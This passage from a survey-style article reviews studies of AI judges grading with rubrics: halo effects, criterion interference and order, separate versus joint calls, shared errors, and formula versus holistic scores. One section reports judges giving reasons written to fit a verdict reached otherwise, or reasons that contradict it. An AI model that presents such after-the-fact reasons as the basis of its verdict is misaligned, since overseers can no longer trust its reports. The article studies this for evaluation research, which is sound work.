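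A better method is to estimate quality and severity, subtract the scores they predict from the actual scores, and correlate the remainders. In the example, the remainders for two criteria correlate at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 0.25. Without halo, the correlation would be zero.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this method to AI judges that grade essays. The statistical model predicts how likely a judge is to give score level k instead of the level below:

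log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the effect of the particular run and τₖ the difficulty of reaching level k. Sunkavalli subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones, put the remainders on a common scale and estimated the halo as their average correlation over all pairs of criteria.

The weak point is θ, the essay's quality, which the model has to estimate from the scores themselves. If every judge overrates the same polished prose, the model counts the polish as quality and its estimate of halo misses the error. If one judge correctly recognizes merit that the others miss, all its scores for that essay rise together and look like halo. Some criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary, may also be truly correlated, which a model with one quality number per essay can't capture.

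### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli used 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each with five scores from 0 to 200. The study also used 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated grading competition, each scored by two trained raters.

Twelve models from four providers acted as judges. Each scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before the English essays. The judges returned all five scores for a Portuguese essay in a single call, and a 100-token limit left no room to reason first. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, although the evidence for this comes from the author's own records.

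The average halo estimate on the Portuguese essays was 0.26, close to the value in the example above. Estimates for individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and all six Claude models fell between 0.15 and 0.22.

The planned comparison with people used two sets of the English essays, for which trained raters had scored separate traits. The raters' halo averaged 0.15. Sunkavalli's threshold for saying that AI judges had more halo was a gap of more than 0.10, and the actual gap exceeded that by only 0.016. But this compared the judges' scores for five skills in Portuguese with the raters' scores for different traits in English.

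Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same traits on the same English essays as the raters, and analysed all the scores together.

| English essays | Trained raters, analysed alone | Trained raters, analysed with AI judges | AI judges, median | AI judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 |

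No AI judge showed more halo than the worse of the two raters on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people, and regards the question as unresolved. One reason for caution is that Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result.

On set 7, the raters' own halo estimates rose from almost nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 when the AI judges joined the analysis, although the raters' scores were the same. A likely explanation is that, with 11 AI judges and only two raters, the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the AI judges' scores. When a rater liked an essay more than the AI judges did, all of that rater's scores were above the estimate, and the analysis counted the disagreement as halo. This could also be why the human scores for the Portuguese essays had a halo estimate of 0.48, higher than 11 of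 the 12 AI judges. The second comparison therefore probably favors the AI judges, and it does not show that they have less halo than people.

The second of the six predictions, that criterion scores will blur together, probably holds for these judges, but the effect is moderate. In the simple model above, about three quarters of the variation left after removing quality and severity was specific to the criterion.

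### Interference between criteria

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria it sees alongside it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces the term "rubric interference" for this effect. For example, a judge might pass an answer on accuracy when that is the only criterion, but fail the same answer on accuracy when the rubric contains nine others.

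The researchers tested this by comparing separate calls with a single call for all the criteria, small sets of criteria with larger ones, and different orders of the same criteria. They also added irrelevant criteria from other conversations. For Qwen3-32B, the largest judge they tested, three of these four tests show how often verdicts stayed the same on HealthBench and ResearchQA. HealthBench uses pass or fail, and ResearchQA is a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4.

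| Change to the prompt | Same verdict, HealthBench | Same verdict, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | 88.7% | 72.0% |
| Criteria in a different order | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Irrelevant criteria added | 89.2% | 72.6% |

Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation alone does not explain the changed verdicts. But reordering the criteria changed almost as many verdicts as judging them all in one call instead of in separate calls. Much of the interference may therefore come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt rather than from particular neighbouring criteria.

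The paper emphasises the more dramatic finding that only 36% of HealthBench answers kept every verdict when Qwen3-32B gave its verdicts in one call instead of separate calls. Independent changes would produce a similar figure, because if each of ten verdicts has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same only 30% of the time.

On ResearchQA, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, the number of criteria made almost no difference. Letting the judge reason first did not make the two scores match more often. Qwen3-14B's separate and joint scores on ResearchQA were the same about 77% of the time, with or without reasoning.

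Interference between criteria can also push scores apart. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer that filled in a missing business term without citing a source. In separate calls, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality. When it scored both in one call, along with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. A halo effect, in which a general good or bad impression shapes every score, should have moved both in the same direction.

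These shifts partly cancel out in the total. On a dataset with three criteria per answer, totals from separate calls correlated with totals from a single call at 0.77 to 0.85, depending on the model. On ResearchQA the correlations were at least 0.90, but the number of criteria there varies from one to eight, and a longer rubric produces a higher total with either method. In reinforcement learning, a shift of one or two points could easily change which of several similar answers gets the highest reward.

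The proposed remedy trains the judge to grade all the criteria in one call the way it would grade each one separately. The judge writes a joint grading, and a program splits it into one piece of analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge computes word probabilities for each piece with only that criterion in its prompt, and training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's. A second term in the training objective preserves the format. The process needs no human labels.

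With this training, Qwen3-8B's agreement between the two modes on ResearchQA rose from 77% to 91%, but Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench. Consistency also did not reliably bring the judges closer to GPT-4.1, the stronger model used as a reference. When the judges graded everything in one call, their agreement with GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench changed by between −4 and +3 percentage points.

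That result fits the paper's caveat that separate verdicts can also be wrong, and that seeing related criteria may sometimes help a judge understand each one. Before training, two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they graded all the criteria in one call.

### The order of the criteria

Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 finding that the correlation between two traits seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the rating form. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order of criteria affects AI judges too. They had six open-weight models score 96 stories on six criteria and 400 summaries on four. The models scored the same texts each time, but the researchers rotated the list of criteria so that each one appeared equally often in each position.

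Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. These judges returned only scores, so the effect may be smaller for judges that write an analysis of each criterion.

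Averaging scores over several orders gave a higher correlation with human ratings than repeating one order the same number of times. This held in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and the gain was statistically significant in six. It was usually small, but GPT-OSS-20B's correlation on the stories rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

Running all the rotations took 12 calls per story and eight per summary. Scoring each criterion separately would have taken only six and four calls, and would have eliminated the order effect, since each prompt would contain one criterion. Averaging over orders therefore makes sense mainly when a few orders are enough or the judge needs to see the whole rubric.

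### What separate calls change, and what they cost

Some benchmarks already score criteria separately. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, the judge checks each of 15 criteria in a separate call without seeing the rest of the rubric, so it can't excuse a failure on one criterion because the answer did well on another. In Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software, the default prompt for a single criterion also includes an instruction to evaluate that criterion independently.

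To test whether separate calls reduce halo, Sunkavalli had the six cheapest judges score 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with one call for each of the five skills. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This was an exploratory test on a small sample, but the reduction is large. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had halo close to 0.16 when they scored all five skills in one call, so choosing a better judge may help as much as separating the calls.

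Some halo effect should remain because the judge still reads the whole answer each time, but part of the 0.16 may be real overlap between the skills.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides the best evidence on cost and accuracy. Three inexpensive language models judged 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Each model judged the pairs once in separate calls and once with all of an answer's criteria in a single call. The researchers also reran the single-call version on about a tenth of the answers to see how many verdicts changed.

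| Judge | Cost, separate calls | Cost, one call per answer | Verdicts that differed between the two | Verdicts that differed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost came from the judge's output, especially its reasoning, which has to cover every criterion whether they are scored together or separately. Some providers also charge less for instructions repeated across requests. The extra cost grows with the length of the rubric. Gemini's bill rose about 2.5 times on a set of dialogues with ten criteria each.

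For all three judges, changing the mode altered more verdicts than a rerun did. Part of the difference could come from model updates, because the two versions ran eight days apart.

Separate calls did not clearly improve accuracy. The researchers made 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each of nine datasets. Only two differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and both favoured the single call. Luna and Gemini matched human scores on essays by English learners about six percentage points more often when they saw the whole rubric. Both graded those essays too harshly, but slightly less so in the single call. Luna's accuracy on one criterion, cohesion, fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

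Human scores may also hide the benefit of separate calls, because people show the halo effect too. In HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks, human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94. A judge that separated the two more carefully could match these ratings less well.

Separate calls therefore reduce halo but don't eliminate it. They are probably worth the extra cost when someone will use the individual scores, for example to tell a student what to work on. They are less likely to be worth it when only the total matters.

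### Mistakes that judges share

Separate calls also can't fix a mistake that every judge makes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares the three language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted option and writes no text. It judges an answer on all the criteria in one request, at a small fraction of a language model's cost. Because it works differently, one might expect it to make different mistakes.

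The researchers took Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several score levels, 12 from each of seven datasets. In separate calls, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%, based on how often each model made the same kind of error elsewhere. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. Using a single call or more expensive language models made little difference to Jev's result.

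Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of difficult cases. Where several people had rated the answer, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But the pattern was just as strong on HealthBench, where the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. The doctors who labelled those 12 cases had been unanimous on 11 of them.

These shared errors may have a cause other than halo. The judges may all read the criteria too literally, or not know conventions that the human raters knew. Whatever the cause, adding more judges is unlikely to help much, since the median verdict of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

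Shared errors are also a problem for Sunkavalli's method. If all the judges overrate the same essays, the model counts the excess as quality, so the halo estimate can be low even though every judge is wrong. To find that kind of halo, researchers have to change the answer itself, as in the dull-prose test of the laptop answer.

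## Do the reasons an AI judge gives lead to its verdict?

An AI judge's reasons usually support its verdict, but they may not have led to it. Judges write coherent reasons for wrong verdicts, and they sometimes reach the right verdict for reasons that have little to do with why one answer is better. Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right can make its reasons worse. Rewarding good reasons as well seems to produce better judges, and better models when those judges supply the reward during training.

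### From assessment to verdict

A generative reward model typically reads a prompt and two answers, writes an assessment, and then names a winner. Each word depends on the words before it, so the assessment can influence the verdict. But the model reads both answers before it writes anything and may already be more likely to pick one of them, so the assessment may just justify that choice.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that when a judge writes out its reasoning first, the final verdict often only repeats a choice the judge has already made in that reasoning. An explanation written after the verdict can't have affected it.

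Developers often train these models on the verdict alone. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, whatever reasons the judge gives. A judge that picks laptop answer A because it states the correct deadline gets the same reward as one that picks A because it is shorter.

Suppose a judge picks answer B, the warm one with the wrong deadline. Its reasons could fail in three ways:

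- They contradict the verdict. The judge writes that A is better on everything important, then picks B.
- They support the verdict but are false. The judge writes that B gives the correct deadline.
- The judge composed them to fit a verdict that something else had fixed. It prefers B because B came first, then writes that B is better organised.

A reader can spot a contradiction by reading the explanation alone, and a false reason by checking it against the answers being judged. Reasons produced after the verdict was already reached are harder to catch, because they may all be true.

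### Contradictions

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, counted how often models' explanations contradicted their answers in code review. They took more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models whether each program met its specification. Two of their three prompts asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation. GPT-4o then checked whether the explanations supported the answers.

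In roughly 2,900 reviews each, GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation 61 times and Mistral-Small-3.1's did so 158 times. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program after giving reasons to approve it. In most of Gemini-2.0-Flash's, it approved a program despite describing faults in it. These rates are only a rough guide, because GPT-4o checked for contradictions in reviews that included its own, and all five models are now dated.

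Asking for an explanation also changed the verdicts. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 59% when it also had to explain its answer. It gave the verdict before the explanation, so the request for an explanation must have caused the increase. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to explain.

Sometimes an AI judge's score only partly conflicts with its reasons. In two case studies from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with expert graders of students' mathematics, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many points.

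### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

Most wrong verdicts come with reasons that fit them. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve AI judges compared pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, including truthfulness and naturalness. Human readers then saw 390 of the judges' explanations without the answers and said which answer each one favoured. When the judge had chosen wrongly, readers identified its choice from 87% of the explanations and the correct choice from only 2%. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

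Asking judges for reasons did not reliably improve their verdicts either. On a scale of 0 to 100, their agreement with the annotators rose by 1.4 points when they handled all five criteria in one call and fell by 1.5 when they handled each criterion separately.

This looks a lot like sensemaking, the habit that let interviewers form an impression of a student from random answers. The code reviews are an even closer parallel, because a model that rejects a correct program has no real fault to describe. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 explanations of such rejections. In almost half, the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example that could prove it. In another 14%, they claimed that the program broke a requirement that was not in the specification.

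The resemblance has limits. Interviewers felt well informed after hearing random answers, but these studies did not test whether explaining a verdict makes a judge more confident. The explanations also gave some indication of whether a verdict was correct. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, reasons for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the annotators' own reasoning, compared with 36% to 39% for correct verdicts. To use that signal, a developer needs human reasons for comparison, and usually has none. The readers also had to say only which answer an explanation favoured, not whether the verdict was wrong. The third of the six predictions, that fluent reasons will accompany poor verdicts, therefore has good support but has not been fully tested.

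### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two papers from February 2026 score judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started with expert reviewers' written reasons for preferring one answer to another. GPT-5 split these into separate points and dropped vague ones, leaving three to seven per comparison. Each judge gave five reasons and a verdict, and another model matched its reasons to the human ones. One reason could match only one human point, so a broad remark couldn't earn credit several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is

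average over comparisons of (total match score ÷ number of human reasons)

In one comparison, the user asked for adverts of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly preferred answer B. o3's reasons included that A broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini's reasons included B's emoji and its heading, which promised adverts under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length. o3 gave three of the four reasons that humans gave, and o3-mini gave none of them. Across the whole benchmark, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

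The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. A judge gets no credit for a good reason that the reviewers left out, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. A judge can also give false reasons without lowering its score, as long as enough of its other reasons match the reviewers'. Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment", which is too strong. The term usually means that a model hides its real aims, and o3-mini may simply have been careless.

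Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure how often a correct verdict rests on the wrong reasons. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison, then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive differences. These are some of the results on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with human reviews:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons |
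|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Accuracy varies by about six points, while the last column varies by more than fifty. Gemini-3-Pro's figure probably makes it look better than it is, because the model also wrote the reference reasons and did the checking. For HelpSteer3 it summarised human reviews, but for the other two datasets it started from the correct label and wrote reasons to fit, so those reasons may themselves be rationalisations.

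The difference between the first two judges affected training. When Lai and colleagues used each as the reward model for the same smaller model, the reward rose steadily both times, but the trained model improved on outside tests only with Qwen3-14B, and its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues also find that the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned predicts later performance much better than accuracy alone. That share correlated at 0.95 with the trained models' results, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. The contrast appears to depend heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six Qwen3-based reward models in their main comparison, the correlations work out to about 0.90 for correct, well-reasoned verdicts and 0.81 for accuracy. The first is still higher, but six related models aren't enough to establish the size of the difference.

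### What training on reasons changes

Both teams trained judges in two ways, rewarding either every correct verdict or only those supported by good reasons. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rewarding verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Requiring good reasons as well raised consistency to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise.

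They also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. It then began giving verdicts that did not fit those reasons, because nothing rewarded it for getting the verdict right. Evidently, a judge that gives good reasons won't necessarily reach the verdict they support.

Verdict-only training had a less consistent effect in Lai and colleagues' work. On HelpSteer3, it raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% for their 14-billion-parameter judge, but slightly lowered it for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on reasons lowered that share for both judges.

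Models trained with the improved judges also did somewhat better. In Lai and colleagues' tests, their average score across eight benchmarks was 61.7 with the larger judge trained on reasons and 59.4 with its counterpart trained only on verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, creative writing scores rose from 62.0 to 69.1. The gain on hard prompts, from 19.1 to 21.2, was within the margin of error.

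In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found what looks very much like scores bent to fit a verdict. Their AI judge writes its own criteria, picks a winner on each, then names an overall winner. Training it only on the overall verdict raised the accuracy of that verdict from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of its choices on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

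Their remedy uses a second model that sees both answers and one criterion, but not the rest of the rubric or the judge's overall choice. The judge earns extra reward when its choice on each criterion matches this model's. Together with guidance on choosing criteria, this raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%. The criterion accuracies are less certain than the overall ones because an AI model calculated them from human feedback.

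### Checking the reasons as an argument

Human reasons are expensive to collect, and an explanation can differ from them and still be valid. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, a paper from October, therefore do without reference explanations and treat the judge's explanation as an argument to check. An AI system splits it into claims and records which claims depend on which. The method then scores three qualities:

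- Soundness is high if the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from the claims beneath it.
- Coverage is high if the explanation deals with the important differences between the answers, which another model lists without seeing the explanation.
- Decision support is high if the points that the explanation establishes are enough to justify the verdict.

The method calculates decision support by assuming that the chosen answer loses on every criterion the explanation leaves out. Suppose a judge picks laptop answer A and establishes only that A is more accurate. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4. If B won on all the other criteria, the balance would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the explanation doesn't justify the verdict. If the judge also establishes that A is more complete, which has a weight of 0.3, the worst case is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the explanation justifies the verdict.

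Sun and colleagues used these scores to train judges to prefer better-argued explanations among those with the same correct verdict. They then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. In its explanations, Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of that issue 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 87.2% and 93.4%. Even before this training, the explanations mostly responded to the evidence, which is a reason not to dismiss them as invented. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that better explanations don't show how the model reached its decision.

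All these methods use AI models to check reasons, and such checks can be weak. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated explanations of why a request had failed. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and their ratings were barely better than chance at separating sound explanations from unsound ones. Some judges did better when asked a more concrete question, whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. On that question, GPT-6 Luna rated a sound explanation above an unsound one about 97% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. Matching reasons to a reference is probably easier than judging them from scratch. Wang and colleagues got nearly identical scores from two different matching models.

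### Swapping the labels

Researchers can detect reasons composed after the verdict by changing something that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight judges two summaries of the same document. In most tests, both were paraphrases by one model, so neither was clearly better. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. The researchers hid the labels, swapped them or replaced them with meaningless ones, without changing the summaries.

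In one test, the judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict, and then learned the true labels. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Some judges may have changed their verdicts simply because the researchers asked again, but the texts were the same both times, so they can't explain the reversals.

The evidence that explanations follow the labels is weaker. When the verdict stayed the same, the average distance between explanations written with and without labels was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the study's formula, that would make the explanations close to opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe of two defences of the same choice. A more direct test was whether each explanation's language was closer to the label's description of the favoured summary or of the other one. Picking at random would give a score of 0.5. Mistral-7B scored highest at about 0.43, and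 three judges scored 0.10 or less.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a procedure that makes the judge commit to its evidence before scoring. The judge writes notes with quotations on each criterion, scores the summaries from those notes alone, and then ranks them. Reversals fell to between 5% and 22%. However, judges using this procedure rated 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs as ties, so they may have had fewer preferences to reverse. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

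### What written reasons can prove

Written reasons can prove that a judge made a mistake. If the judge writes that answer B gives the right deadline, anyone can check the returns policy and see that it doesn't. Reasons can also show that the judge noticed something, as o3's did with the character limit.

The reasons an AI judge gives can't prove that what it noticed decided its verdict. Mentioning a label doesn't prove that the label affected the verdict, because a judge may repeat it without using it or bring it up only to reject it, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. Leaving out one influence also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false.

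A judge's written reasons may omit some of what shapes its verdict. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model's internal states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a classifier that read judges' internal activations picked the human-preferred answer in 75.6% of cases on one benchmark, while the judges' own verdicts did so in 62.6%. The classifier may have partly learned the annotators' tastes, but the activations evidently contained useful information that the verdicts did not reflect.

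A stronger test is to edit the judge's reasons and have it continue from the edited text to a verdict. If an experimenter changes "A gives the right deadline" to "B gives the right deadline" and the judge still picks A, that reason probably wasn't decisive. If the judge switches to B, the reason can change the verdict, although in the unedited run the choice of A may still have come before the original reason.

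## Does a formula do better than the judge's own overall score?

A formula does not reliably do better than the judge's overall score. Adding up criterion scores by formula helped weaker AI judges pick the better of two answers, but a single overall score usually came closer to experts' grades. When researchers used both as rewards for training, the judge's total worked better than a plain weighted sum. This seems to be because, under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing something essential by satisfying several easy criteria. Newer formulas limit this, and the best one roughly matches the judge's total.

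### What counts as better?

An employer can test whether an interview works by waiting to see how recruits perform. The usual measure is a supervisor's rating, which may itself be a general impression, but the supervisor has watched months of work that the interviewer never saw. Researchers rarely test AI judges this way. They mostly compare the judges' scores with those of people who read the same answers, and polished writing can sway both the people and the AI judges.

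If those people give an overall preference, the comparison favours holistic judging. Suppose most customers prefer laptop answer B because it is warm and well organised. A judge that picks B then counts as right, and a formula that picks A counts as wrong, even though A has the correct deadline. If the outcome is instead the number of criteria that an answer meets, the comparison favours a formula that counts criteria.

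Verified answers avoid both problems but exist only for some tasks. Another option is to measure a judge by how useful its scores are, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They had two judges score each criterion, either as true or false or from 0 to 10, and trained two small models on the scores. Across four sets of medical and scientific questions, the 0–10 scores produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they did so in 7 of 8.

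Yet that judge was less accurate when it used the 0–10 scale, judged against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The scale probably helped anyway because training depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, and true-or-false scores leave more answers tied. So a slightly less accurate judge can be more useful if it separates answers that another judge would score equally.

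Zhang and colleagues also used judges to choose among answers. The judge's pick from four answers scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer from the same model, and its pick from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. One round of revision based on the judge's feedback raised scores by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

These outcomes are closer to job performance than agreement with a preference label is, but they still come from an AI judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final answers against rubrics, and it may share some blind spots with the judges under test. The training experiments used the same weighted formula throughout, so they can't show whether a formula does better than the judge's own total.

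### One overall score against a sum

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with a rubric. In the simplest, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score in one call. Two others use a formula:

- In the list-of-items method, the judge passes or fails each item in a separate call and a program counts the passes.
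- In criteria decomposition, a language model breaks the rubric into subcriteria, and a program weights them to fit 85 artificial examples.

The remaining two methods change only the prompt. One has a language model rewrite the rubric, and the other uses software that searches for wording that reduces errors on artificial examples.

Five AI judges graded four tasks that experts had already scored. The error in this table is the average distance between a judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, averaged over the five judges.

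| Task | Formula tested | Error with one overall score | Error with the formula | Judges that did better with one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted subcriteria | 12.9% | 15.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Responses to harmful requests | Weighted subcriteria | 11.9% | 25.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Biology answers | Count of items | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Ordering DNA online | Count of items | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |

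The single score beat the formula on three of the four tasks. The report's headline finding, that these judges cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing them with older or smaller models that also gave a single score, so it doesn't measure the advantage over a formula.

The way people graded each task probably explains part of the result. Experts gave each essay a holistic score from 1 to 6, which suits a judge that does the same. For harmful requests, the human graders mainly decided whether the model had complied. Splitting that question into nine subcriteria may have produced middling scores where people saw a clear yes or no. Experts graded the biology answers using lists of up to 22 items, and this was the only task where a formula helped. Only the three smaller judges gained from it, and with 48 answers, most of the differences could be due to chance.

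Average error also measures something different from validity. A formula that scored every answer one point too low would have a large error but correlate perfectly with the experts' grades, and a developer could fix it by adding a point. The table therefore doesn't show that the formulas ranked answers worse.

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) found that formulas did better than the judges' direct overall scores. The test used 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of mostly mathematics, reasoning, coding and exam questions, with reliable labels showing which answer is better. Each judge gave the answers direct overall scores. It also compared the criteria two at a time, rating how much more important one was than the other from 1 to 9, and a standard calculation turned these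 ratings into the formula's weights. In one version, each rating was a range, which was narrower when the judge reported more confidence.

With GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest of the four judges, the direct scores picked the better answer 69.8% of the time, and this version of the formula did so 75.4% of the time. Blending the two raised the figure to 77.6%. With Qwen3.5-35B, the strongest judge, the direct scores were right 87.4% of the time, and no formula or blend beat them on the same ten-point scale. On a five-point scale, a blend was right about one percentage point more often than the direct scores.

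One reason may be that stronger judges already combine criteria well. Another may be that a weighted sum of several scores produces fewer ties than one whole number from 1 to 10. In an example from the paper, both answers got the same direct score, but the formula separated them. If ties account for much of the gain, asking the judge for finer overall scores might work almost as well.

The blend, called DualJudge, resembles the procedure from hiring research in which a person's overall judgment becomes one more score in a formula. It gives the structured score more weight when the judge's comparisons are more consistent. For example, a judge that rates accuracy as twice as important as clarity, and clarity as three times as important as tone, should rate accuracy as six times as important as tone to be consistent. The structured score gets all the weight if the comparisons are fully consistent,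 and about half if the standard measure of inconsistency is 0.10.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Breaking up a grading task doesn't always involve a formula. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four prompts for checking an answer against a reference text. In every case, the judge itself decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. The study therefore provides evidence about how to direct a judge's attention, but not about whether a formula does better than the judge's own overall score.

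With one prompt, the judge had to split the answer into small claims and check each one. With the other, it had to use a holistic rubric of similar detail and not split the answer. On ASQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, the holistic prompt was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate for all four judges. It was also 2 to 7 points more accurate on QAMPARI, where answers are lists. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, splitting the answer was slightly more accurate.

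Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one reveals false claims but not missing facts. If an answer correctly gives only two of four required facts, both claims pass. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of the incomplete answers incomplete when it split the answer, compared with about 47% with the holistic prompt. When it instead split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, it labelled 87% of them incomplete.

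This large gain depends on how the examples were labelled. Zhang created the incomplete answers by taking half of the reference's facts, so checking the reference fact by fact closely matched the way the labels were made. Zhang also labelled 60 examples by hand, using a looser standard of completeness. When the judges' unchanged verdicts were marked against these labels, splitting the answer beat the holistic prompt for every judge.

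None of these studies cleanly isolates how a judge gets from its criterion scores to its verdict. Dev and colleagues and He and colleagues compare formulas with overall scores, but they also change the prompts or the model calls. A closer equivalent of the hiring studies would take the criterion scores and the overall verdict from the same grading, apply the stated formula to the scores, and compare the formula's result and the verdict with an independent outcome.

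### Which works better as a training reward?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues call the formula "explicit aggregation". The judge marks each criterion separately as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0), and a program computes

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Under "implicit aggregation", the judge sees the prompt, the answer and all the criteria with their importance labels, and gives a single rating:

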